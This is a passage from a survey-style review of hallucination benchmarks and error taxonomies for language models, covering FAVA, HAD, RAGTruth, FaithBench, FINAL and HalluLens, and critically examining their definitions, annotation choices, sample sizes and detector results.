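| Invented | 22.2 | 16.7 | 15.4 | 52.2 |
| Subjective | 50.0 | 70.5 | 2.0 | 31.3 |
| Unverifiable | 17.2 | 35.3 | 25.0 | 43.4 |

FAVA was better overall, and it reached an F1 of about 80 on both models' answers in the simpler task of detecting whether a sentence contains any error. Scores for individual error types vary much more between the two sets of answers. GPT-4's F1 for subjective statements falls from 50.0 to 2.0, and FAVA's F1 for invented statements rises from 16.7 to 52.2. For FAVA, only the entity scores, which are based on the most cases, are fairly steady. The averages printed in the paper (48.1 and 47.2 for FAVA) are not the means of the six type scores (44.8 and 41.1).

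### Two attempts to repair the definitions

In *PFME*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2024) objected that the six types lack standard criteria, especially the invented, subjective and unverifiable types. They redefined them using two properties. An error is verifiable if evidence directly contradicts the statement, and modifiable if changing a small part of the sentence can correct it. Entity and relation errors have both properties. Contradictory sentences are verifiable but not modifiable, because they rest on a false premise. The invented, subjective and unverifiable types have neither property.

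For the disputed types, then, the two properties don't help, and everything depends on the added descriptions:

- An invented statement refers to something impossible, or to an entity found neither in reality nor in any known work of fiction. The example is a novel called *Iron Hammer and Water*, attributed to the writer Italo Calvino.
- A subjective statement typically contains superlatives or emotional adjectives, and the opinion has to be the model's own.
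- An unverifiable statement is speculative or private but fits the known facts, such as the claim that Calvino liked a small pudding after dinner.

The new rule about whose opinion a sentence expresses settles some real cases. One sentence in FAVABench says that JetBlue is "generally regarded" as the most luxurious airline on domestic US flights, and annotators marked it as subjective. Under the new rule it would probably not be subjective, because it reports what other people think, and surveys or reviews could confirm or refute that. But the description of invented statements creates a new conflict, because it includes statements that violate historical facts or the laws of physics. Evidence can refute those, so they should be verifiable.

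Deng and colleagues built the criteria into a detector that splits a text into sentences, retrieves evidence and works through the error types as a decision tree. With Llama 3 8B and five pieces of evidence per sentence, it reached an overall F1 of 30.9, while ChatGPT with FAVA's original prompt reached at most 22.2. Without evidence, the new detector scored 15.6. The criteria, the splitting and the retrieval all changed together, so the gain doesn't show that the new definitions are clearer. The test cases were 500 items from FAVA's training data, with errors that language models had inserted under the old definitions. No human annotators tried out the new ones.

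Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) made the same objection in *FRED* and chose a simpler remedy, merging the three disputed types into one called unverifiable. For financial text, they added temporal errors (a wrong date, period or order of events) and numerical errors (a wrong amount, percentage or ratio). Both would mostly have been entity errors in FAVABench, which gives a wrong birthday as its example of that type. The split makes sense in finance, where an analyst would correct a figure from the wrong fiscal year differently from a miscalculated one.

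The reference changed as well. FRED checks answers against supplied financial documents, so it tests source faithfulness, while FAVABench tests against the web.

Merging spares annotators a difficult decision, but it gives the same label to an invented acquisition and a vague opinion about a company's prospects, which need different corrections. The merged type can also include contradictions. In an example that Tan and colleagues give to language models, the statement that a restructuring was "merely a PR move and had no financial impact" counts as unverifiable, even though, according to the reference, the restructuring contributed to growth.

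Their own results complicate the case for merging. Before turning to finance, they trained Phi-4, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on FAVA's synthetic data with all six original types. It scored 93.6 on invented, 90.3 on unverifiable and 85.1 on subjective statements, but only 54.9 on entity errors, so the supposedly ill-defined types were the easiest to detect. The most likely explanation is that a language model told to insert "an invented statement" produces recognizable patterns, which the detector learns. People who label natural errors can't rely on those patterns, so the objection to the definitions may still be right.

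The financial data have the same weakness. Three language models inserted the errors into correct answers. Temporal errors made up 30.8% of the total and relation errors 7.7%, but these shares reflect the insertion procedure, not how often models make such errors in practice. On test items from the same procedure, the trained Phi-4 scored between 86.0 and 94.5 on every type. OpenAI's o3, which was only prompted, scored 83.8 on temporal errors but 29.4 on contradictory ones. Part of that gap probably arises because o3 was not trained on the boundaries Tan and colleagues draw between error types.

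### A tree of eleven types

FAVABench covers only answers to requests for information. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one set of eleven types intended for many tasks, including summaries, stories, dialogue and mathematics. The types are arranged in a tree. The top level separates faithfulness from factuality, the second has five groups, and the third has the eleven types.

| Branch and group | Type | Example |
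|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: instruction | Task type inconsistency | asked to add up numbers, the model removes duplicates |
| | Task requirement inconsistency | asked for a broad category, it gives a narrow one |
| Faithfulness: input | Contradiction with input content | asked about "Imposter Syndrome", it writes "Imposters Syndrome" |
| | Baseless information | correcting a sentence about a barking dog, it adds a squirrel |
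| | Information omission | correcting the same sentence, it drops the dog's foe |
| Faithfulness: internal | Contradiction within output content | a White Grapefruit Mule becomes a Red Grapefruit Mule |
| | Structural incoherence | a recipe lists the same milk three times |
| Factuality: contradiction | Factual recall error | it says that Messi now plays for Barcelona |
| | Factual inference error | it explains old cartoons by digital coloring |
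| Factuality: fabrication | Fabricated entity | a "Sapphire Lattice" of undersea crystals makes water turquoise |
| | Fictional attribution | Tsar Nicholas II negotiated secretly over a new monarchy |

The tree deals with the choice of reference by assigning error types to tasks. Baseless information, for example, is an error only in tasks where the output must stay faithful to the input.

Several types cover errors other than false or unsupported statements. A model that removes duplicates from a list when asked to do something else has performed the wrong task, but the resulting list may be accurate. For an omission, the detector has to report as its "span" text that is missing from the answer. Mishra and colleagues had criticized surveys for extending the word "hallucination" to errors that nobody can trace to specific words. The wider scope is useful to a developer who wants to catch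 every kind of bad output, but a hallucination rate based on it would mix falsehood with failure to follow instructions.

Some boundaries inside the tree are also unclear. A recall error concerns one fact and an inference error concerns several, so the choice between them depends on how an annotator counts facts. A fictional attribution is by definition a claim that reliable sources can neither confirm nor directly refute, but according to the annotation criteria, careful analysis can refute it.

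To get enough examples of every error type, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert a single error into correct outputs and then check the results against written criteria. The training set has 90,172 items, about a third of them without errors. For the test set, HADTest, two annotators checked 1,240 of the altered outputs and found that only 66.37% met the criteria without editing. They edited some of the rest until they qualified, which brought the number of hallucinated outputs to 1,124. The researchers then added the same number of correct outputs, for a total of 2,248. Annotators did not check the training items this way, so a fair share of them may be labeled with the wrong type or contain no proper error.

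The main detector, HAD-14B, was trained from the open 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5. On HADTest, it correctly judged whether an output was hallucinated in 89.10% of cases and gave the correct label in 83.05%. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reached 63.08% and 40.30% with a prompt. Half of the items are correct, so a system that always answered "no hallucination" would give the correct label half the time, more often than GPT-4o did. A human judge accepted 96 of 110 corrections that HAD-14B proposed when it had identified the type correctly.

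The advantage mostly disappears on naturally occurring errors. On FaithBench, which consists of ordinary summaries written by language models, HAD-14B's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hallucinated and on clean summaries) was 51.85%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o reached 56.29%, and a version of the detector trained only to classify text as hallucinated or not reached 57.74%. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that inserted errors can't reproduce the variety of natural ones, and that real answers often contain several errors, while the training items each contain one.

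The results for individual types are hard to use because the paper's figures conflict. One table shows that HAD-14B caught 9 of the 54 factual inference errors, but a matrix of predicted and true labels shows 45. The table implies an overall accuracy of about 76%, well below the reported 83.05%. The matrix implies 79.7%, which an earlier version (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *HAD*) reports for a different detector with 8 billion parameters, so the matrix probably shows that detector's results. Factual recall errors are difficult in both the table and the matrix, with only 21 or 25 of 66 labelled correctly. In the matrix, the detector mistook 20 of the other recall errors for inference errors and 20 for correct text.

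### Twenty-two types in Arabic answers

*HalluTruthQA-4K*, from August 2026, has the longest list, with 5 broad and 22 narrow types, and uses natural errors. Fanar-1-9B-Instruct, a model designed for Arabic, answered 4,000 questions about Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography. Annotators found hallucinations in 1,789 of the answers and marked 2,419 spans, each with a written explanation. They marked the shortest span that included the whole error. For example, when the model named verses 18 and 29 of a surah instead of 18 and 77, they marked only the "29".

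| Broad type | Narrow types include | Share of spans |
|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | wrong entity, date, number, place, role or cause | 58.9% |
| Context inconsistency | unsupported claim, wrong citation, wrong source | 27.4% |
| Factual fabrication | invented entity, source, event or explanation | 11.1% |
| Nonsensical or irrelevant response | off-topic answer, unintelligible text | 1.5% |
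| Logical inconsistency | invalid inference, self-contradiction, false denial | 1.1% |

The mix of errors varies greatly by subject. Factual contradictions account for 92.6% of the errors in science and 79.8% in history, but 60.9% of the errors in Islamic knowledge are context inconsistencies, perhaps because answers about religion often cite scripture and scholars. Fabrications make up 28.7% of the errors in geography, or about 230 of the roughly 270 in the whole corpus. A study of fabrication using this corpus would therefore mostly cover one model's errors in geography.

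Because the narrow types overlap, the choice between them can change an error's broad type. The paper classifies the wrong verse number as a numeric error, which is a kind of factual contradiction. But it also fits the definition of a citation mismatch, a context inconsistency in which the answer links a claim to the wrong verse. In another example, the model credits Moses with building ships, where the reference answer names Noah, and also cites the wrong verses. The paper labels this a wrong source attribution, although the wrong prophet on its own looks like an entity error. The high share of context inconsistencies in Islamic knowledge may partly result from such choices.

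So far, the types have been used more to describe the corpus than to test detectors. The list of released data fields includes spans and explanations but no error type. The competition that Alansari and colleagues describe used the corpus only for yes-or-no detection and for picking the right answer out of six.

### How many cases a type needs

A longer list of types leaves fewer cases for each. The table shows how precisely a benchmark could measure a detector's recall on some of the types above. The 95% margins are for a detector that truly finds half of the errors, and they come from the standard approximation, which is rough for the smallest samples. The number of relation errors is an estimate from the earlier version of FAVABench, which had about 150 ChatGPT answers averaging 1.9 errors each.

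| Type and dataset | Cases | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Relation errors by ChatGPT, early FAVABench | about 8 | ±35 |
| Logical inconsistency, *HalluTruthQA-4K* | about 27 | ±19 |
| Task type inconsistency, HADTest | 40 | ±15 |
| Factual inference error, HADTest | 54 | ±13 |
| Structural incoherence, HADTest | 197 | ±7 |

When a type has only eight cases, finding one more error raises a detector's recall by 12.5 points, so the large swings in FAVABench's scores for single types are unsurprising. This noise also affects an average over types, since relation errors are less than 3% of the errors in FAVABench but determine a sixth of the average.

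The figure for logical inconsistency is optimistic because it uses the whole Arabic corpus. The test portion has 40% of the questions, so if the errors are spread evenly, it contains about 11 logical inconsistencies, divided among three narrow types. Three or four cases per type are too few to usefully measure a detector's performance.

A margin of error of ±10 points requires about 96 cases. Natural logical inconsistencies make up 1.1% of marked spans, so collecting 96 of them would take some 8,700 spans, or about 14,000 answers from the same model, and experts would have to check every answer. Inserting errors on purpose takes much less work, which is why HADTest has at least 40 cases of every type. But results on inserted errors may carry over poorly to natural ones, as HAD-14B's near-chance score on FaithBench suggests. For natural errors, a benchmark of a few thousand answers can support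 separate scores for the common types, while the rare ones are better reported as counts with examples.

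## Categories by relation to the evidence and by harm

The error types in FAVABench and its successors describe what is wrong inside a sentence. Other benchmarks label how a statement relates to the supplied evidence, especially whether the evidence contradicts the statement or does not contain it. Some also judge how much the error matters. Such labels suit retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents and a language model answers from them. Developers of these systems need to know whether the model misread the documents or went beyond them.

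### Conflict or addition, evident or subtle

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 17,790 responses from six 2023 models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The models answered everyday questions using three retrieved passages per question, described restaurants and bars from structured data, and summarized news articles. Annotators marked 14,289 hallucinated spans, and 43.1% of the responses contain at least one. They gave each span one of four labels, which combine two distinctions.

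| Label | Definition | Source | Model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | a direct contradiction that is easy to verify | about 500 injured people went to Kathmandu, most by road | a team airlifted 500 injured people |
| Subtle conflict | a departure that alters the intended meaning | the restaurant is crowded all the time | the restaurant is in a crowded area |
| Evident baseless information | made-up details without support | the restaurant offers takeout | it offers takeout and delivery |
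| Subtle baseless information | inferred details, insights or sentiments | a customer praises the happy hour | the happy hour runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm |

The distinction between conflict and baseless information is the usual one between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. The line between evident and subtle is less clear because it combines ease of checking with severity. Niu and colleagues define an evident conflict as one that a reader can verify without much context, but when discussing their results they call the evident types the more severe ones. A subtle error, such as a slightly softened drug warning, could do more harm than an evident one, such as a misspelled name, partly because fewer readers would notice it.

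Even the published examples don't clearly fit their categories. Subtle baseless information is supposed to cover assumptions and common norms "rather than explicit facts", but the hours of a happy hour are explicit facts. Delivery is a natural guess about a restaurant that offers takeout, so an annotator could reasonably swap the labels on these two examples.

The dataset also has two marks that are at least as informative as the four labels. The first, "implicit_true", identifies additions that may well be true, such as a local officer's name that the article does not give. Niu and colleagues still count these as hallucinations, but other researchers can use the mark to exclude them. It applies to 13.5% of all spans and 29% of those in question answering.

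The second mark, "due_to_null", concerns empty fields in the restaurant data. An empty field means the value is unknown, but models often treated it as "no" and described the restaurant as lacking the feature. Annotators labelled such statements as evident baseless information and added the mark. Marked statements account for 209 of GPT-4's 354 spans in the restaurant task, but only 69 of GPT-3.5's 384. GPT-4 has 8% fewer errors than GPT-3.5 in this task when these spans are counted and 54% fewer when they are excluded.

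Researchers often ignore the four types when they use the data. The detectors that Niu and colleagues tested did not predict types, so recall is the only result broken down by type. It was higher for evident errors than for subtle ones. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests a detector on the question-answering part of the data and merges all four types into one yes-or-no label per answer.

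### Sentences with nothing to check

*ANAH* (Ji, Gu and colleagues, 2024) labels whole sentences and adds a category for those without factual content. Its dataset has about 12,000 sentences from 4,300 answers in English and Chinese, all to questions that an encyclopedia article can answer. GPT-3.5 wrote some of the answers when given the article, and an early version of InternLM-7B, a small open model, wrote the others without it. GPT-4 drafted the labels, and human annotators checked and corrected them.

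One question asks about the mathematical work of the Persian scholar Omar Khayyam. The four sentences of the answer happen to illustrate all four labels:

- **No hallucination:** Khayyam was a mathematician and poet, best known for his work in algebra and geometry.
- **Contradictory:** He wrote a book called *Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle*. Annotators replaced the title with *On the division of a quadrant of a circle*.
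- **Unverifiable:** He worked on the theory of numbers and contributed to the development of the decimal system. Annotators deleted the part about the decimal system.
- **No fact:** The model hopes that its reply is helpful.

The "contradictory" label here depends on how complete the article is. The article lists three surviving mathematical works, and the *Treatise* is not among them. This omission is good evidence against the title but does not contradict it, since Khayyam could have written a book that is now lost. Min and colleagues likewise treated gaps in Wikipedia as refutations.

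The "no fact" category keeps pleasantries from counting either as supported claims or as hallucinations. It covers about 2% of sentences and is hard for a model to apply. GPT-4's draft labels matched the human ones for 84% of contradictory sentences and 76% of unverifiable ones, but for only 29% of those with no fact. GPT-4 tended to apply "no fact" to sentences that summarize or contain unclear references.

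| Answers | No hallucination | Contradictory | Unverifiable | No fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, with article | 89.9% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| English, without article | 41.3% | 24.1% | 32.9% | 1.7% |
| Chinese, with article | 74.9% | 8.0% | 16.1% | 1.1% |
| Chinese, without article | 31.8% | 28.1% | 35.9% | 4.3% |

Unverifiable sentences outnumber contradictory ones in every row, so a benchmark that counted only contradictions would miss more than half of these hallucinations. The table doesn't isolate how much the article helped, because different models wrote the answers with and without it.

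Sentence labels also let Ji, Gu and colleagues study how errors build up within an answer. In English, 58.5% of sentences that followed a hallucinated sentence were also hallucinated, against 14.6% of those that followed only hallucination-free ones. They interpret this as a snowball effect. However, the figures appear to pool GPT-3.5's mostly correct answers with InternLM's mostly faulty ones. In a pooled sample, an early error suggests that the weaker model wrote the answer, so the gap would appear even if no error caused another.

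### Questionable, benign and unwanted

Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, added a judgement of whether a reader would mind the hallucination. Their benchmark tests source faithfulness in summaries. Annotators mark spans and choose from these labels:

- **Questionable:** People could disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all. A train is 2 hours and 45 minutes late, and the summary has "almost 3 hours".
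- **Benign:** It is clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports it, and a reader would accept or welcome it. The passage mentions President Biden, and the summary adds his first name.
- **Unwanted:** It is clearly a hallucination and is not benign. An unwanted hallucination is intrinsic if the passage contradicts it, as when someone eats a pizza in the passage and throws it away in the summary. It is extrinsic if it is neither supported by the passage, nor inferable from it, nor factual. For example, the passage mentions only that someone ordered a pizza, and the summary calls it yummy.

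"Extrinsic" is narrower in FaithBench than in the usual definition because true additions count as benign. The statement that Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel would be extrinsic for most researchers but probably benign in FaithBench.

The definitions also don't settle how to label a true statement that contradicts the passage. Bao and colleagues give the example of a passage that states that water has a smell and a summary that describes it as odorless. They call this a hallucination even though it is true, but don't assign it one of the labels. It could be "intrinsic", because it contradicts the passage, or "benign", because world knowledge supports it and a reader may welcome the correction.

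The summaries come from a public leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells RAG software. Bao and colleagues wanted annotators to focus on hard cases, so they looked for summaries on which five popular detectors disagreed. They grouped the ten models' summaries of each passage and kept 115 groups with at least seven such cases. Removing unsuitable passages left 75 groups, or 750 summaries. Eleven annotators, mostly specialists in hallucination detection, labelled them in two rounds and discussed disagreements in the second. They agreed much less when benign and questionable cases counted as separate classes.

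### How the threshold changes the ranking

A summary can contain spans with different labels, so Bao and colleagues gave each summary its worst label. From mildest to worst, the labels are benign, questionable and unwanted. They calculated three hallucination rates for each model and ranked the models on each rate.

| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.00% (1) | 53.33% (1) | 66.67% (2) |
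| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.00% (2) | 53.33% (1) | 61.33% (1) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.00% (3) | 54.67% (3) | 68.00% (3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.00% (3) | 61.33% (4) | 82.67% (7) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.33% (5) | 66.67% (6) | 77.33% (5) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.00% (6) | 64.00% (5) | 69.33% (4) |
| Phi-3-mini | 65.33% (7) | 74.67% (7) | 80.00% (6) |
| Command R | 68.00% (8) | 84.00% (10) | 92.00% (10) |
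| Mistral 7B | 69.33% (9) | 77.33% (8) | 84.00% (8) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.33% (10) | 78.67% (9) | 85.33% (9) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet changes position the most. It shares third place with Llama 3.1 70B when only unwanted hallucinations count, but falls to seventh when every label counts, while Llama stays third. Each model wrote 75 summaries, so the rates are easy to convert into counts:

| Worst label in the summary | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
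|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 36 | 36 |
| Questionable | 10 | 5 |
| Benign | 16 | 10 |
| No hallucination | 13 | 24 |

The two models wrote the same number of summaries with unwanted errors. In the remaining summaries, Claude more often added something the annotators considered acceptable or debatable. Someone who wants a readable news digest might not mind the difference, but Llama would have been the better choice for summarizing witness statements, where even a true addition is out of place.

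Which model ranks first also depends on the threshold for counting an error. GPT-4o had fewer summaries with unwanted errors than GPT-3.5 Turbo (30 against 33), but more with a hallucination of any kind (50 against 46). These differences are too small to mean much, because with 75 summaries per model, the 95% margin of error around a rate of 48% is about 11 percentage points in each direction. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates don't show how often newer models hallucinate. They also don't show how often these ten hallucinated in ordinary summaries, because the passages were deliberately hard.

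### Detectors on the hard cases

Most detectors performed close to chance on FaithBench. The best was RAGAS, which splits a summary into claims and checks each one. With GPT-4o as the checker, it reached a balanced accuracy of 62.3%, where guessing gives 50%. When GPT-4o judged whole summaries directly, it reached 52% or 56%, depending on the prompt. The most common mistake was to label an unwanted hallucination as consistent with the source. Scores were low partly because Bao and colleagues had picked passages on which detectors disagreed, and several of those detectors were in the test.

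Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, improved on these results with an LLM judge called FaithJudge. To assess one model's summary, the judge is also given the other nine models' summaries of the same article, with the spans that human annotators marked and the label of each span. With OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting as the judge, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the same model using the best prompt that contained no labelled examples.

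Much of this gain probably comes from mistakes that several models share. Some of the passages are meant to confuse models. In one, "Hourglass" is both a song by the electronic duo Disclosure and an album by James Taylor, and GPT-4o's summary put the song on the album. If annotators have marked this mistake in another model's summary, the judge only has to recognize it. With more annotated examples, FaithJudge caught more hallucinations and wrongly flagged only slightly more summaries that had none.

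Tamber and colleagues use FaithJudge to rank new models on a fixed set of articles, and it works well for that. It can't check a summary of a new document until people have labelled other summaries of that document.

The 84.0% also excludes the difficult middle of the scale. Tamber and colleagues gave each summary the most severe label that a majority of its annotators supported, then scored the judge only on the 396 unwanted and 203 consistent summaries, leaving out 84 benign and 67 questionable ones. Adding these back from the published counts lowers the balanced accuracy to about 78%, if benign summaries count as clean and questionable ones as hallucinated, as Bao and colleagues counted them. That is still far above the earlier detectors, although the majority labels make the comparison inexact.

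When the judge could also answer "benign", it labeled only 10 of the 84 benign summaries correctly. It labeled 51 of the others consistent and 23 unwanted. Tamber and colleagues therefore use FaithJudge only for yes-or-no decisions.

### Should true additions count as harmless?

Bao and colleagues introduced the benign label because users often value what a model adds from its own knowledge and reasoning, such as a first name or a short explanation that makes a summary easier to follow. If a benchmark treats adding the first name in "Joe Biden" as the same kind of error as the one about the thrown-away pizza, its score is a poor measure of harm, and developers have a reason to make their models copy the source more closely.

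Niu and colleagues took the opposite view in RAGTruth, treating an unsupported detail as a failure even when it is true. They observed that language models often get detailed facts wrong, partly because their knowledge goes out of date, and that developers of RAG systems usually instruct models not to add unsupported facts.

The two positions partly address different questions, namely how much harm a model's additions do and how the model is likely to behave on other documents. Suppose that a model adds ten outside details to its summaries, and nine of them are true. FaithBench would probably label most of the nine as benign and the tenth as unwanted, which reflects the harm fairly. But the model's behavior was the same in all ten cases, and a reader who sees only the summaries can't tell which detail is false. The total number of additions is more useful than the number of false ones for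 predicting what the model will do with the next document.

Whether a hallucination counts as benign also depends on the reader. Bao and colleagues concede that they assume most people know the US president's first name. They list "Overeating causes obesity" as a benign summary of a sentence about eating a lot for lunch, though many readers would find it irrelevant or rude. Some readers would also dispute another benign example, which calls a university's student body "diverse" because 23% of its students are minorities and its international students come from 90 nations.

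Annotators' own knowledge also affects how they label a summary. In a trial run, the FaithBench annotators struggled with passages about European sports because they did not know the terminology, so Bao and colleagues removed those passages. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, give a similar example from golf. An article mentions that Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and a summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. Someone who knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket would call the summary faithful, while someone who doesn't would find no support for it in the article.

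Ding and colleagues replace the benign label with one called "out-dependent", which leaves the reader's approval out of the definition. If D is the document, E is outside knowledge and s is a sentence of the summary, then s is out-dependent when

D ⊭ s and E ∪ D ⊨ s

In words, the document alone does not imply the sentence, but the document and outside knowledge together do. Annotators must cite a reliable web page for the outside knowledge so that others can check their decision. A sentence that neither the document nor outside knowledge supports is "contradicting" if the document contradicts it and "fabricated" if not. Sentences with two readings that would receive different labels are "ambiguous". For example, one summary describes a factory moving "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007", but the document supports 2007 only as the date of the protests, not of the move.

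Ding and colleagues applied these labels to 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries of FaithBench passages, including new summaries they generated with more recent models. About 6% of the sentences by GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, were unfaithful. On average across models, about 9% of sentences were out-dependent, so how this class is treated can change a model's result considerably.

The new label is easier to apply consistently than "benign", but it covers both interpretations of the document, such as the golf summary, and added general facts, such as the remark about overeating. A user who accepts interpretations but not additions would need a further distinction. The formula combines the document with all outside knowledge, so any true statement missing from the document satisfies it, even an irrelevant one. The definitions also hold only if the document doesn't conflict with outside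 knowledge, which excludes cases like the odorless water.

### Locating errors against a source

LLM judges also have trouble with true additions, even when clearly instructed to check only against the source. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues studied this problem in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025; Findings of ACL 2026). They asked language models to find every error in a summary and built a benchmark, FINAL, to score the results.

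Each error in FINAL has a short description in ordinary language, with no error type or marked span. For example, a source gives the ages of the astronauts Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin as 38 and 39, and the summary gives both as 39. The description states that Armstrong's age is wrong. Peisakhovsky and colleagues chose this format because a span can leave the error unclear. In another of their examples, the police allow a company to continue operating, but the summary describes it as "ordered by the police to cease operations". If an annotator marks that whole phrase, a reader might think that the company was ordered to close, but by somebody else.

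The FINAL benchmark contains 1,405 summaries with 2,131 errors. It builds on DeFacto, a dataset in which annotators had explained what was wrong with each summary. Peisakhovsky and colleagues rewrote these explanations as separate errors, had GPT-4o propose more, and checked its proposals by hand, which raised the number of errors by 31%. Of 500 summaries that the original annotators had passed as consistent, 128 contained errors, which suggests that people labelling without such help can miss many errors. The team also removed 181 summaries with proposed errors that the annotators could not settle, such as an accident described as "serious" when the source mentions only that the injured needed hospital treatment. FaithBench would probably have included such cases as questionable, so FINAL's scores apply to clearer errors.

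GPT-4o scores a model by matching the model's list of errors to the benchmark's list. Its matches were close to human annotators' matches, with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92. The table gives results for four models from 2024, which reasoned step by step before answering.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
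| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Splitting the summary into claims first, as in FActScore, lowered the average F1 from 0.60 to 0.55. Even when the models were given only summaries that contained errors, the best F1 was 0.71, so most of the difficulty was in finding the individual errors rather than deciding which summaries had any.

Many false alarms occurred because the models did not detect that a statement followed from the source. Others were about details the summary left out, although the prompt was only about facts in the summary.

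For each model, Peisakhovsky and colleagues examined 150 errors that it had missed. The largest group for every model was true statements that the source lacks. In their example, the source mentions a Japanese spacecraft that landed on an asteroid, and the summary correctly names the asteroid as Ryugu. They suspected that models miss such additions because the added facts match the models' existing knowledge. To test this, they estimated GPT-4o's confidence that the added facts were true and found it was high for most of them. When they replaced each true addition with a similar but false one, such as a different British city as the site of a protest, GPT-4o detected 88.1% of the cases it had previously missed.

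The source supported the false additions no better than the true ones, so a judge that checked only against the source should have treated both alike. A second attempt might have caught some of the missed errors, but hardly that many. GPT-4o apparently checked whether the additions were factually correct, although the task was to check whether they were faithful to the source. In the experiment by Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5.4 tended to do the opposite and flag true additions, but the references there were short answers, not whole documents.

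Accepting true information that the source doesn't contain can raise or lower a judge's score, depending on the benchmark. FaithBench groups benign hallucinations with consistent text, so it counts accepting them as correct. FINAL counts accepting such additions as a missed error, and so does RAGTruth unless researchers exclude the "implicit_true" spans.

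## Categories by where the error comes from

The labels described so far are based on comparing a statement with evidence, so they don't show why the model produced it. In the invented answer about Marie Curie, the model may have learned her correct birth year, 1867, but reproduced it as 1876. It may instead have learned the wrong year from a web page with a typo, or had no year in its training data and produced a plausible one. The sentence is the same in all three cases, but correcting the web page would help only in the second. The benchmarks HalluLens, HALoGEN and PRISM try to separate errors by origin in different ways.

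### Consistency with the training data

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define a hallucination as output inconsistent with what the model had access to, in its training data or in the prompt. They start from Ji and colleagues' requirement that output be faithful to a source. A chatbot answering a question without a document has no such source, so later surveys substituted real-world facts. Bang and colleagues think the substitute should be the training data instead, because that is what the model had to work with.

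Bang and colleagues do not count a false statement as a hallucination if the model learned it from its training data. For example, if a model's data end before the 2024 Paris Olympics and it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Games, the answer is a failure of factuality rather than a hallucination. They treat popular misconceptions the same way, so they classify TruthfulQA as a test of factuality. They exempt any statement that some part of the training data supports, even if other parts contradict it.

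They give two practical reasons for separating the problems. First, a factuality benchmark needs an outside source whose contents change and are sometimes disputed, while a finished model's training data stay the same. Second, the remedies differ. Training a model to refuse when uncertain reduces hallucinations but adds no knowledge, whereas giving it documents to consult can correct outdated facts.

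HalluLens changes the meaning of both older terms. Under its definitions, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt or is not supported by it. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the prompt neither supports nor refutes it. An unsupported detail in a summary, a standard example of an extrinsic hallucination in the older usage, can therefore count as intrinsic.

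The main objection is that outsiders can't apply the test. *The HalluRAG Dataset* (2024) describes training datasets as vast, often opaque and in some cases unpublished. To prove that a statement is an extrinsic hallucination, someone would have to show that nothing in trillions of words supports it. The test also doesn't count falsehoods that the training data supports, and a large crawl of the web probably contains some support for every widespread falsehood. That may be acceptable to a developer who wants to know whether a model reproduces its data accurately, but a user who receives the falsehood is still misinformed.

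### Known pages and invented names

Bang and colleagues accept that training data are opaque, and they work around it by choosing questions for which they can guess what the data contain. Wikipedia stands in for material that a model has seen, since the major models probably all trained on it. Invented animals, medicines and businesses stand in for material that no model can have seen. Software writes new questions for every evaluation, so developers can't train a model on the test. The benchmark has three new tasks:

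- **PreciseWikiQA** has 5,000 short questions, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. The software picks 500 Wikipedia pages from each of ten difficulty levels, based on how central a page is in the network of links. Llama 3.1 70B writes a question and a reference answer from one section of each page, and later judges the models' answers.
- **LongWiki** has 250 questions that need at least a paragraph, such as the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. An LLM judge checks the answers against Wikipedia claim by claim, as in FActScore.
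- **NonExistentRefusal** asks about things that don't exist. For 8,000 names, the software mixed words from real names, which produced the animal "Penapis lusitanica". Language models made up another 1,950 names of businesses, events and products. A model fails if it treats the thing as real.

Results varied little when the questions were fresh. Over three runs of PreciseWikiQA, a model's hallucination rate had an average standard deviation of about one percentage point. Annotators found 97.2% of 250 sampled reference answers correct. The LongWiki judge was less reliable, agreeing with human annotators on 76.8% of claims.

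Bang and colleagues tested 13 models, all from 2024. The first three columns of results below come from PreciseWikiQA and the last from NonExistentRefusal.

| Model | Questions refused | Wrong, among answers given | Correct, among all questions | Invented names accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.77% | 26.84% | 31.62% | 6.88% |
| GPT-4o | 4.13% | 45.15% | 52.59% | 42.31% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.68% | 56.24% | 18.96% | 36.94% |
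| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.09% | 48.37% | 8.73% | 13.18% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.77% | 81.19% | 17.34% | 86.36% |

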